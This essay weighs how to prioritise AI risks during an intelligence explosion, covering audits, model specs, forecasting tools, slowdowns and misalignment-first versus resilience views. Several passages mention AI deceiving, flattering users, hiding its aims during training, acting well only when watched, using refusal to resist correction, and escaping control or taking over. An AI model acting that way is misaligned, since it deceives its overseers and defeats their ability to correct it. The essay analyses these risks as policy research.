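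The argument therefore depends on whether companies really wait for visible problems to be solved. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve alignment, which suggests that unsolved problems can hold development back. But a participant in the debate over Davidson and Hadshar's article pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the participant, kept using them. Companies under enough competitive pressure may hardly wait at all, which would make work on visible problems safer than Dai suggests.

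Research can also help with both kinds of problem. A tool for finding deliberate deception might reveal a subtler fault that nobody was looking for. Dai's main advice, to make hidden problems understandable to the people who decide on releases, is useful either way. Following it gives companies a reason to wait and outside researchers a better idea of what to look for.

### Can one problem help with another?

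Medicine has already had the kind of helpful accident that Bales imagines for AI. In 1937 the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

AI may already have had a mild version of this in the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei gave as one reason for slowing development.

The response to an accident can make other problems worse. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to safer nuclear power stations, but it also hardened opposition to building them, and some utilities burned coal instead, which polluted the air. An AI accident could likewise concentrate power if a frightened government restricted the best models to a few people.

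The benefit of a warning accident could also be modest. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a limited accident, and the response to it would halve the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The overall risk of catastrophe would then fall from 10% to 8.5%. Neglecting safety in the hope of a useful warning would cancel that gain if it added just 1.5 percentage points of risk elsewhere.

Growing wealth can help too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war. They also expect great wealth to make sharing more attractive, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous fortune is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But the evidence about richer societies comes from growth over decades, which gave voters and governments time to change their priorities. An intelligence explosion could produce new weapons before voters and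 governments become more cautious.

Preparation makes a helpful response more likely. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger American drug law since 1933, so when the elixir began killing people, Congress already had a bill to work from.

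## Which measures help with several problems at once?

The 1938 drug law made medicines safer, but it did nothing about wars or coups. A country that faces several dangers and can't tell which will come first might get more from a cross-cutting measure, meaning an action that reduces several problems at once. Supporters of almost any policy can claim that it helps with everything. Four tests make such claims easier to compare:

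- How many problems does the measure reduce, and by how much?
- Does it make any problem worse, as surveillance against homemade weapons can by strengthening a dictator?
- Does it work in time? People have to adopt a measure as well as invent it.
- Does it fail together with the other measures?

The risk that measures will fail together is easy to overlook. Two measures against the same danger might each have a 50% chance of working, and either would be enough if it worked. If they are independent, both fail 25% of the time. If both depend on whether the same government is willing to act, both fail 50% of the time. A third measure that needs the same government would then add nothing. One that doesn't need the government would cut the chance of total failure from 50% to 35%, even if it had only a 30% chance of working.

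### Five small cuts or one large one?

Suppose five existential catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening. A broad measure lowers each chance to 9%, while a narrow measure lowers just one of them to 7%. The broad measure seems better, since it removes five percentage points in total and the narrow one removes three.

That sum is right only if no two of the catastrophes can happen together. Otherwise, preventing one may achieve nothing because another happens anyway. The table shows by how many percentage points each measure reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe. The last two columns assume that the broad measure has a 50% chance of working and the narrow one a 90% chance.

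| How the catastrophes overlap | Broad | Narrow | Broad, may fail | Narrow, may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| All five are independent | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Four always coincide, and the narrow measure targets the fifth, which never coincides with them | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| All five coincide | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If four of the five catastrophes always happen together, the broad measure's reductions in the risk of those four count only once, so the narrow measure is better if it targets the fifth. If all five always happen together, the narrow measure is useless because the other four still happen.

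The chance of failure matters about as much as the overlap. If no two catastrophes can happen together, the broad measure is better only when its chance of working is more than three-fifths of the narrow one's. Broad measures probably fail more often, since many require institutions to change their habits, while engineers can test a narrow measure such as a DNA-screening program before anyone relies on it.

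The calculation is simpler for disasters that society can survive. If they are equally harmful and don't worsen one another, the broad measure prevents five units of expected harm, compared with three for the narrow one, however much the disasters overlap.

### AI tools for judgement and coordination

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) proposes speeding up the development of AI tools that help people foresee problems and agree on what to do. Some, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, would improve judgement. Others would help rivals cooperate. An automated negotiator could search a huge number of possible deals for one that every side prefers, and an AI arms inspector could report violations without revealing anything else it had seen.

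These tools could help with nearly all of the eight dangers, from racing to the treatment of digital minds. It is hard to estimate how much they would help with any one danger, because even a good forecast only helps if somebody acts on it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will build the most profitable tools anyway, so a deliberate effort might bring some of them forward by only weeks or months. They argue that this could still be decisive if it means a defence arrives before the danger it protects against. Suppose a new weapon becomes possible in month 20, and a tool for detecting it would normally be ready in month 24. Speeding up the tool by six months makes it ready two months before the weapon. But if a health ministry takes a year to adopt the tool, it will be unprotected for ten months. Their suggestions therefore include better interfaces, trusted brands and institutions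 that are ready to adopt tools quickly.

An advantage of this approach is that anybody can start building a helpful tool, whereas delaying a harmful one often requires wide agreement.

Coordination tools can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that these tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. Plotters could use a negotiation tool to agree on how to divide the spoils, or a forecasting tool to work out which generals would resist. With a tool for making unbreakable commitments, a state could make credible threats to extort concessions, and society might commit itself to a bad choice before it was wise enough to make a better one.

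### How good are AI forecasters?

AI forecasting has improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professional team by 12 points, so choosing good bots matters more than using many.

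Other tests had similar results. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes this result and admits doubting a year earlier that AI forecasters were close to human performance. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company and so has an interest in the question, but the scores support the change of view.

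The most important questions in an intelligence explosion are harder than the ones in these contests. For example, a government would want to know how a new law would change the chance of an accident, which requires a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than the best humans at conditional forecasts.

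Even a good conditional forecast can make one thing seem to cause another when a third causes both. An AI forecaster might avoid this by making estimates for every combination of the other possible causes. Ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible, though expensive, for a machine. Nobody has shown that this works in practice. The institute is testing how well AI understands cause and effect on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

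Even the best forecasters, human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Forecasting tools may therefore be least reliable on AI progress, which would determine when most of the other dangers arrive.

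### Would anybody use the tools?

Alexander notes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade and closed it in 2020, although its forecasts had a good record. AI forecasts are much cheaper than those from a team of top human forecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but price was not the main obstacle for agencies that already had the forecasts.

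Fact-checking has a similar problem. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on each. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet participants became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment shows an accurate tool doesn't automatically make its users more accurate.

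Corrections can work when people trust them. On the social network X, users write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a note was attached. However, notes often appear only after a post has mostly finished spreading.

Trust in the underlying models may be the bigger difficulty. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, the authors replied that distrust might delay some uses, and that tests of models' honesty could help. The reader still worried that even perfectly fair tools would seem biased to the left to half the public and biased to the right to the other half. The reader suggested building a separate model with completely public training data.

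### Can better information prevent power grabs?

Rose Hadshar thinks some of these tools could make it harder for a small group to take control. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (Hadshar, 2026) is a deliberately one-sided case for this, which she wrote in half an hour, expecting others to argue the opposite.

She starts with history, observing that leaders who dismantle democracies often attack free expression early, although some scholars think they usually attack the courts first. Control of information matters in coups too. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Spain's attempted coup of 1981 fits this account. Armed men held the parliament overnight, but King Juan Carlos condemned them on television and ordered the army to stay loyal, and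 the coup collapsed the next day.

Hadshar then argues that people who correctly understood their own interests would rarely vote for a leader or party that meant to take power from them, and would support courts and legislators who resisted. She acknowledges that a very powerful executive could still take power by ignoring public opinion, or by making a deal with powerful companies at the public's expense.

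These tools could help without new laws, and even if only some people used them. Journalists could use AI to search public records and satellite images for signs of a plot, and an AI adviser could warn a few important decision-makers before they made a serious mistake.

Hadshar says that two sceptics, Ben Stewart and John Bridge, prompted the note, but she doesn't set out their arguments. One possible objection is that people often tolerate a power grab they understand. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in 2020 by asking Americans to choose between imaginary candidates. Candidates who took openly undemocratic positions lost only about 12% of their support on average, because most voters cared more about party or policy. Hadshar could answer that these voters misjudged their long-term interests, but correcting that would take a very good tool.

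A second objection is that AI may weaken the historical pattern. The king's broadcast worked because it could change Spanish officers' minds. A robot army loyal to one person would obey that person whichever side seemed to be winning. Better information would help most before such an army existed, while voters, officials and soldiers could still refuse to build it.

So the case for using these tools seems fairly good against a slow erosion of democracy but weak against a sudden AI-enabled coup. Most of them do little harm if they fail, but plotters could also use the forecasting and planning tools.

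### Audits, safety frameworks and whistleblowers

Journalists and voters can act only on what they can find out, and AI companies still control most of the evidence about their systems. Three American states have passed laws that would give outsiders more of that evidence (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

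| Measure | Main requirements for large developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
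| White House Accord | Monitor models, form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, have a board committee review the results | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

Most of these requirements concern misaligned AI and dangerous weapons. California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident in which AI helps make weapons, commits serious crimes without human oversight or escapes control, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Singh (2026) reports in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* that the accord asks companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

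None of this deals directly with a chief executive who uses an obedient model to gain power, or with the welfare of AI systems. An audit could still help prevent a power grab if the auditors looked for secret loyalties as well as accidental faults. Forethought's *Our research*, a summary of the group's papers, includes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendation that AI projects run such audits.

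The laws could also ease competitive pressure a little. A company has less reason to skip an audit if its rivals can't skip theirs. Under California's law, a company that weakens its published safety framework must explain the change, so customers and rivals can notice.

Whistleblower protection could help with almost any hidden problem. But California's law protects only staff whose work involves managing serious risks, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention independent evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect an employee who gives METR too much information, which Korbak says OpenAI accused him of doing.

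### Would the audits be independent and quick enough?

The accord is much weaker than it looks. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards in place a month later. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

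The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Such a firm could also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the greatest dangers, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat pollution experiment supports the same concern. AI companies could finance a central fund to pay their auditors, as in that experiment.

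Desai warns that smaller companies may be unable to afford audits, which would leave fewer companies in the industry. A secret government review could catch a model that helps with bioweapons, but the public couldn't tell whether officials were using the review to gain an advantage for themselves. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged Trump to publish the confidential framework that the government uses to review new models.

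The Illinois audits may also come too late. They begin in 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers, and then take place only once a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits. More frequent checks, triggered by a rise in a model's abilities, would detect such growth sooner than a fixed schedule.

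The METR reviews show that voluntary access can reveal something useful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center therefore goes too far in arguing, as Duball reports, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. But a company can end voluntary access whenever a review becomes inconvenient, which may be when the public needs it most.

### Written rules for AI behaviour

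AI companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. A rule in these documents against helping with power grabs would partly replace the check that soldiers and officials now provide because they can refuse orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes such a rule and applies it even to requests from Anthropic.

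Many documents also include instructions for models not to flatter people. A flattering AI adviser could assure a president that an illegal plan is popular, or a chief executive that a model is safe despite its suspicious behavior. Honest advice would help leaders with nearly every decision they face during an intelligence explosion.

A company can add a rule to all its models quickly, without waiting for a legislature, but getting the models to follow it is harder. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, although the company's written rules already discouraged flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. Competition could therefore be one way such a rule is undermined, because companies may lose customers by following it.

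Rules against power grabs have a different weakness, which is that copies of the same model will probably all respond to an unlawful order in the same way. Ten officers who judge the order independently will probably include at least one who refuses it, even if each has only a 20% chance of refusing. With ten copies of a model that has the same 20% chance, the chance of any refusal stays close to 20%. Plotters could also test different wordings on the model in private until it accepted one. Using several companies' models would help, unless they all shared the same weakness.

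Some refusals could be dangerous. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president, and each might order the AI that runs the army's supplies to cut off the other's troops. Whatever the AI does will affect who wins, and refusing both orders could leave soldiers without food. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, a paper by Davidson that Forethought summarises, concerns conflicts like this one. A misaligned system could also use its right to refuse as an excuse to resist correction, so developers would have to let it decline orders but not sabotage them.

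Governments may use versions of a model that the public doesn't. Stefan Torges points out in another paper on Forethought's list that companies can't oversee how armies, intelligence agencies and police forces use AI, and that legislatures mostly can't see it. He suggests legal rules for AI in government and model specs written for government systems. These would cover the customers most able to carry out a coup, but a legislature would have to pass the rules and keep checking that officials followed them.

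Rules written for today's models might also last too long. James Tillman argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations could all keep them in place. The rule against power grabs might be worth keeping, but a rule requiring an AI to deny having feelings could remain after the evidence stops supporting it and make the mistreatment of digital minds harder to notice.

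### Would slowing down help with everything?

Slowing AI development seems to be the broadest measure, because fast research makes the challenges arrive together. In the earlier overload example, ten problems arriving in one year left 30 units of trouble unmet. The same problems would leave 20 units unmet if spread over two years, and none if spread over four.

Slowing AI development helps by spreading the problems over more time. If a company postpones a training run by six weeks and then continues at its old speed, every problem arrives six weeks later, but the problems are just as close together. Such a delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. Limiting the computing power available for AI research would come closer to spreading the problems out.

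Supporters of an international agreement want to go much further than any single company has. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for a treaty to slow AI down. A treaty could buy time and also reduce competitive pressure, because no country would have to fear that slowing down would let a rival win.

But slowing the development of the most advanced models wouldn't stop existing ones from becoming cheaper to run, so more and more people could use them for cyberattacks or propaganda. A slowdown could also delay AI tools for vaccines, forecasting and finding security flaws. If a weapon and its defence both depend on the same advance in AI, both arrive later and the gap between them may be just as long. A slowdown helps more when the defence doesn't need better AI, as with protective equipment or a tested emergency plan.

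Enforcing a slowdown creates its own dangers. Inspectors would need authority over data centres, and a government might exempt its army from a limit it imposed on companies, which would increase the government's advantage over everyone else. Inspecting every country's computing power equally would avoid this, but it would require trust that the countries lack. AI inspectors might eventually help if both sides trusted the AI.

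Extra time to prepare also has diminishing returns. Suppose an intelligence explosion that began today had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each year of preparation removed 10% of the remaining risk. The first year would lower the risk by two percentage points, and each later year would lower it by less. If each year of waiting also carried a 0.5% chance of some other catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented, it would be worth waiting about 14 years. But if each year of preparation removed only 1% of the remaining risk, it would not be worth waiting even one year.

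A moderate slowdown therefore seems more likely than any other measure here to help with most of the challenges, because most of them get harder when institutions have less time. A complete halt is more doubtful. It would reduce the danger from new systems further, but it would need stricter enforcement, and institutions would probably get less preparation done in its later years than in its first.

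### Which measures would fail together?

Hadshar argues that better information tools make a set of measures more robust because the tools hardly depend on government or on AI companies' policies. If a hostile government repealed the audit laws, journalists could still use AI to investigate it. However, the tools do depend on AI that people can safely rely on.

| Measure | Needs a willing government? | Needs cooperative AI companies? | Needs trustworthy AI? |
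|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for judgement, including tools against power grabs | No | Partly | Yes |
| Audits and transparency laws | Yes | Partly | No |
| Written rules for AI behaviour | Only for government systems | Yes | Yes |
| Slowing development | Yes, for more than short delays | Partly | No |

A model that could hide its real aims during training could also follow its written rules only when watched, and give a misleading forecast when it mattered. AI tools and behaviour rules could therefore both fail for the same reason. Audits and slowdowns could still work in that case, but a government that put winning a race above everything else might abandon both.

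There is a case for combining a measure that needs trustworthy AI with one that doesn't, because the two are less likely to fail together. Forecasting tools and audits, for example, would be a safer pair than forecasting tools and behaviour rules, which both need trustworthy AI. Auditors could also test whether the forecasting tools give slanted answers about AI regulation, where a misaligned model or its maker would have the most to gain.

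## Does compounding favour broad work or a focus on one problem?

Pairing forecasting tools with audits makes sense if several problems deserve attention at once. But some people think one problem should come first. Others would work on several, strengthen society in general, or address whatever causes most of the problems.

### Misaligned AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far smarter than people would wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own aims. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call this "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, though they don't claim certainty. If they are right, people would not survive to live under a dictator.

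Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to an imaginary kind of nuclear power station that earns more money as its uranium becomes more enriched, until at some unknown level it ignites the atmosphere. In their analogy, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, also from the supplement, they accept that bioterrorism and nuclear war are real threats that shouldn't be ignored, but say that investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into making superviruses. If the threshold for AI really is unknown, society can't count on a smaller disaster to warn it in time.

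Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that work on other AI problems would also deal with the danger from superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares grants that the problems overlap a little, but says that deepfakes and AI-assisted bioterrorism need quite different remedies from superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky have spent years watching acquaintances who work in policy campaign on such issues, and as far as they can tell, none of it will prevent superintelligence. Soares adds that elected officials have often responded well when he talked about extinction directly. However, the officials who agree to meet him may be unusually receptive.

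There is also a political argument for a single focus. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence, and in *Keep the Coalition Large* they hope to win support from people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare and self-driving cars. If 60% of legislators would vote for a ban, and 60% of those would also accept limits on military drones, a bill containing both would get only 36% of the votes, unless the limits won over some opponents of the ban.

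A ban on superintelligence would prevent an AI takeover and hold off any weapons that only a superintelligence could invent, but it wouldn't stop a president from using a weaker, obedient model in a coup. Some people would leave such later problems for advanced AI to solve.

### The case against single-issue voting

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake, partly because a fix for one problem can worsen another, as a merger of AI projects might. They also point out that most of the challenges of the Industrial Revolution weren't about steam engines or spinning jennies. Someone who studied only steam engine safety would have had little to offer on child labour or crowded cities.

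Some decisions will also come up before anyone has settled whether AI is safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. A field that worked only on alignment would miss the chance to shape these agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want some of the preparation to be useful against dangers nobody has thought of yet, because nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the following century.

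In a forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter wrote that the risk of AI takeover "overwhelms concern for all of the other issues". The commenter finds low estimates of that risk unfounded, and asks what people who put it at about 10% expect to happen in the other 90% of cases. The question is fair, but the risk doesn't have to be as low as 10% for the other challenges to matter. They matter in any future where humans stay in control, and how much they matter depends on how likely those futures are.

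### General resilience

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a superintelligence could overcome every obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should become better at withstanding and adapting to whatever happens. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power, and the danger this was meant to prevent might never arrive.

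Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to the Industrial Revolution. They think its effects will spread as fast as people and organisations change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation called STABL and called for "a broad portfolio of defenses", with resilience at the centre and alignment in a lesser role. They think any defence that requires every model to be safe will fail, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticise both AI companies' chief executives and many of the industry's harshest critics for assuming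 that superintelligence would make the limits of institutions irrelevant.

Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their example. AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They look for ways to make the trials faster, such as testing drugs in computer simulations, instead of dismissing the problem or dismissing AI, as many people do. Their approach would suit a society facing an engineered pandemic, because a vaccine is no use until somebody has tested it.

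Narayanan (2026) said in his July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the resilience framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about whether one is coming, not only about what to do if it does.

Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether an intelligence explosion is coming by asking AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled in speed, research can accelerate a good deal before AI can write an acceptable paper by itself.

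MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Supporters of resilience could use the same sign to decide when their exception applies. They would have to prepare for this beforehand, because a few months of runaway progress would leave too little time to negotiate a treaty.

### One upstream cause

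If several problems share a cause, it may be best to work on that cause. Racing is usually proposed as the shared cause, because it leads companies to neglect safety, gives states a reason to attack one another and discourages concern for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists "pacing the frontier" among the company's three policy priorities. OpenAI envisions joint action by AI companies along with government incentives, and says it will publish detailed proposals soon.

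*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead blames AI's harms on powerful companies that face little regulation or opposition. It argues that the same companies cause the harm whether AI is a crude imitator of human text or close to superintelligence, so people who disagree about the technology could still campaign together. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, treats rapid automation as the background condition that makes all the AI risks more likely and harder to handle.

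These diagnoses can lead to opposite policies. Someone who blames the companies' power might want to break them up, while someone who blames the race might want to merge them. Slowing everybody down avoids that conflict, though enforcing a slowdown has its own dangers.

Upstream work also has to come early. If a race has already led someone to publish instructions for making a pathogen, ending the race won't make them secret again. The people best placed to act may also lose their influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they expect most of this bargaining power to disappear once AI does the research.

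### Where the four views part

People disagree most about how likely misaligned AI is to be fatal. Suppose that, if no AI takeover happens, there is a 20% chance of some other existential catastrophe. The table shows how many percentage points cutting either risk by a tenth would add to humanity's chance of avoiding both.

| Chance of AI takeover | Gain from cutting takeover risk by a tenth | Gain from cutting the other risks by a tenth |
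|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If the chance of takeover is 90%, work on the other risks is nearly worthless, because it helps only in the 10% of cases where humans are still in charge. At 20%, work on the other risks is as valuable as work on preventing takeover.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median chance of a little over 5% to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters other than takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares' estimates are far higher than all of these.

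The table assumes that removing a tenth of either risk is equally easy. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to impossible to align superintelligence with current methods, so they want to stop companies from building it. If a ban were as unlikely to succeed as alignment, even a 90% risk might not justify putting everyone to work on reducing it.

The choice also depends on the order of events. If a survivable problem, such as a collapse of public trust in government, came first and made takeover much more likely, even someone who cared only about preventing takeover might choose to work on trust. But if superintelligence arrived next year, that work might achieve nothing.

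MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several of these problems to arise early, including attempts by people to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that little time may be left. Both could be right if the early problems and superintelligence arrive within a year or two of each other.

People also disagree about whether broad work puts too few people on each problem to matter. Suppose 100 people can either all work on one problem or divide equally among five, and the benefit on each problem grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. They produce 10 units of benefit on one problem, or about 22 if divided among five. But if a problem needs at least 50 people before any work on it helps, dividing them produces nothing. Studying a new danger is usually more like the first case, since the first few researchers find the easy results. A ban is more like the second, because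 a ban that leaves out one leading country may only change which country builds superintelligence.

The answers that would favour each view are roughly these:

| View | Would misaligned superintelligence be fatal? | What comes first? | How strong are the links between problems? | Does broad work achieve much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI first | Almost certainly | Superintelligence | Weak | Very little |
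| Several problems at once | Quite possibly | Some survivable problems | Strong, with frequent side effects | Yes |
| General resilience | Probably not | Survivable problems, over many years | Weak or strong | Yes |
| One upstream cause | Either answer | The shared cause, while people can still change it | Strong, and mostly from one source | Mainly at the source |

Whether strong links between the challenges favour broad work depends on which way the links run. If most of them start from racing, they favour a narrow effort against racing. If most of them lead to AI takeover, they give people who care only about takeover a reason to work on other problems. They favour broad work most clearly when they run in many directions, so that nobody can tell in advance which fix will make another problem worse.

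### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, though by "AI risk" it used to mean mainly misaligned AI. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). Its current top three are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics, which it calls nearly tied (*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*).

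A group of emerging challenges comes next, including digital minds, space governance and the gradual loss of human control through competition. War between great powers follows, then factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

The ranking is based on what one more person could achieve, so a smaller problem can rank above a larger one that already has plenty of people. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, but only tens work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. Suppose AI takeover is five times as large a problem, 50 people work on power concentration, and each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of either problem. An extra person would then achieve about four times as much by working on power concentration. Takeover would have to be 20 times as large for an extra person to achieve as much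 on either problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares might well say it is.

In the same 2025 update, 80,000 Hours removed "improving institutional decision making" from the list, saying that such general approaches were hard to compare with specific problems. It still considers them very important, so the removal does not necessarily count against broad work. The organisation also wrote that power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the others. If so, the problems on the list are too connected to rank entirely separately. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways.

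### One person's choice and the whole field's

An individual can specialise without believing that only one problem matters. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining the ideal worldwide division of effort, finding the problems that fall furthest short of their share, and picking one that suits you. It thinks a person might achieve 100 times as much in a job that fits them well, which could easily outweigh the difference between the first and fourth problems on a ranked list. A good economist, for example, should look for a way to apply economics to one of these problems rather than retrain as a biologist.

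Specialists can also lead others to work on a problem. MacAskill attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, when very few people studied misaligned AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the influence of that early work is one reason he now studies the neglected challenges. Space governance may be at a similar stage. It has so few experts that persuading a handful of them that AI matters to their work could change the field.

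Estimates of takeover risk run from 5% to near certainty, which is a good reason for the field as a whole to keep people on several problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that focusing on one challenge isn't the same as ignoring the others, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't want people to drop everything else. The practical difference is mostly about how many people should work on each problem, and whether anyone checks one group's proposals for harm to another's.

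The value of such checks depends on how large the side effects are. Suppose a field has ten projects that each remove one point of takeover risk, but two of them also each add three points of risk elsewhere. The net benefit is four points. If the field replaced one of the harmless projects with reviews of the rest, and the reviewers eliminated the side effect of one harmful project, the net benefit would rise to six points. If each side effect added only half a point, the same reviews would lower the net benefit from 9 points to 8.5.

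Reviewers should include people who work on other problems. A researcher who wants to merge AI projects could ask a specialist in coups to look for weaknesses in the plan. Such review matters more for a plan that could change national policy than for a study of how one model represents lies.

Presidents, legislators and the heads of AI companies can't specialise in this way. A single decision they make about who may use a powerful model affects the risk of misuse, the balance of power and the pace of the AI race, so the warning against single-issue voting applies most strongly to them. It also applies to a campaign that starts to win. A small group that demands a ban can leave the details of enforcement to others, but if a government is about to adopt its plan, somebody has to decide who will control the inspectors.
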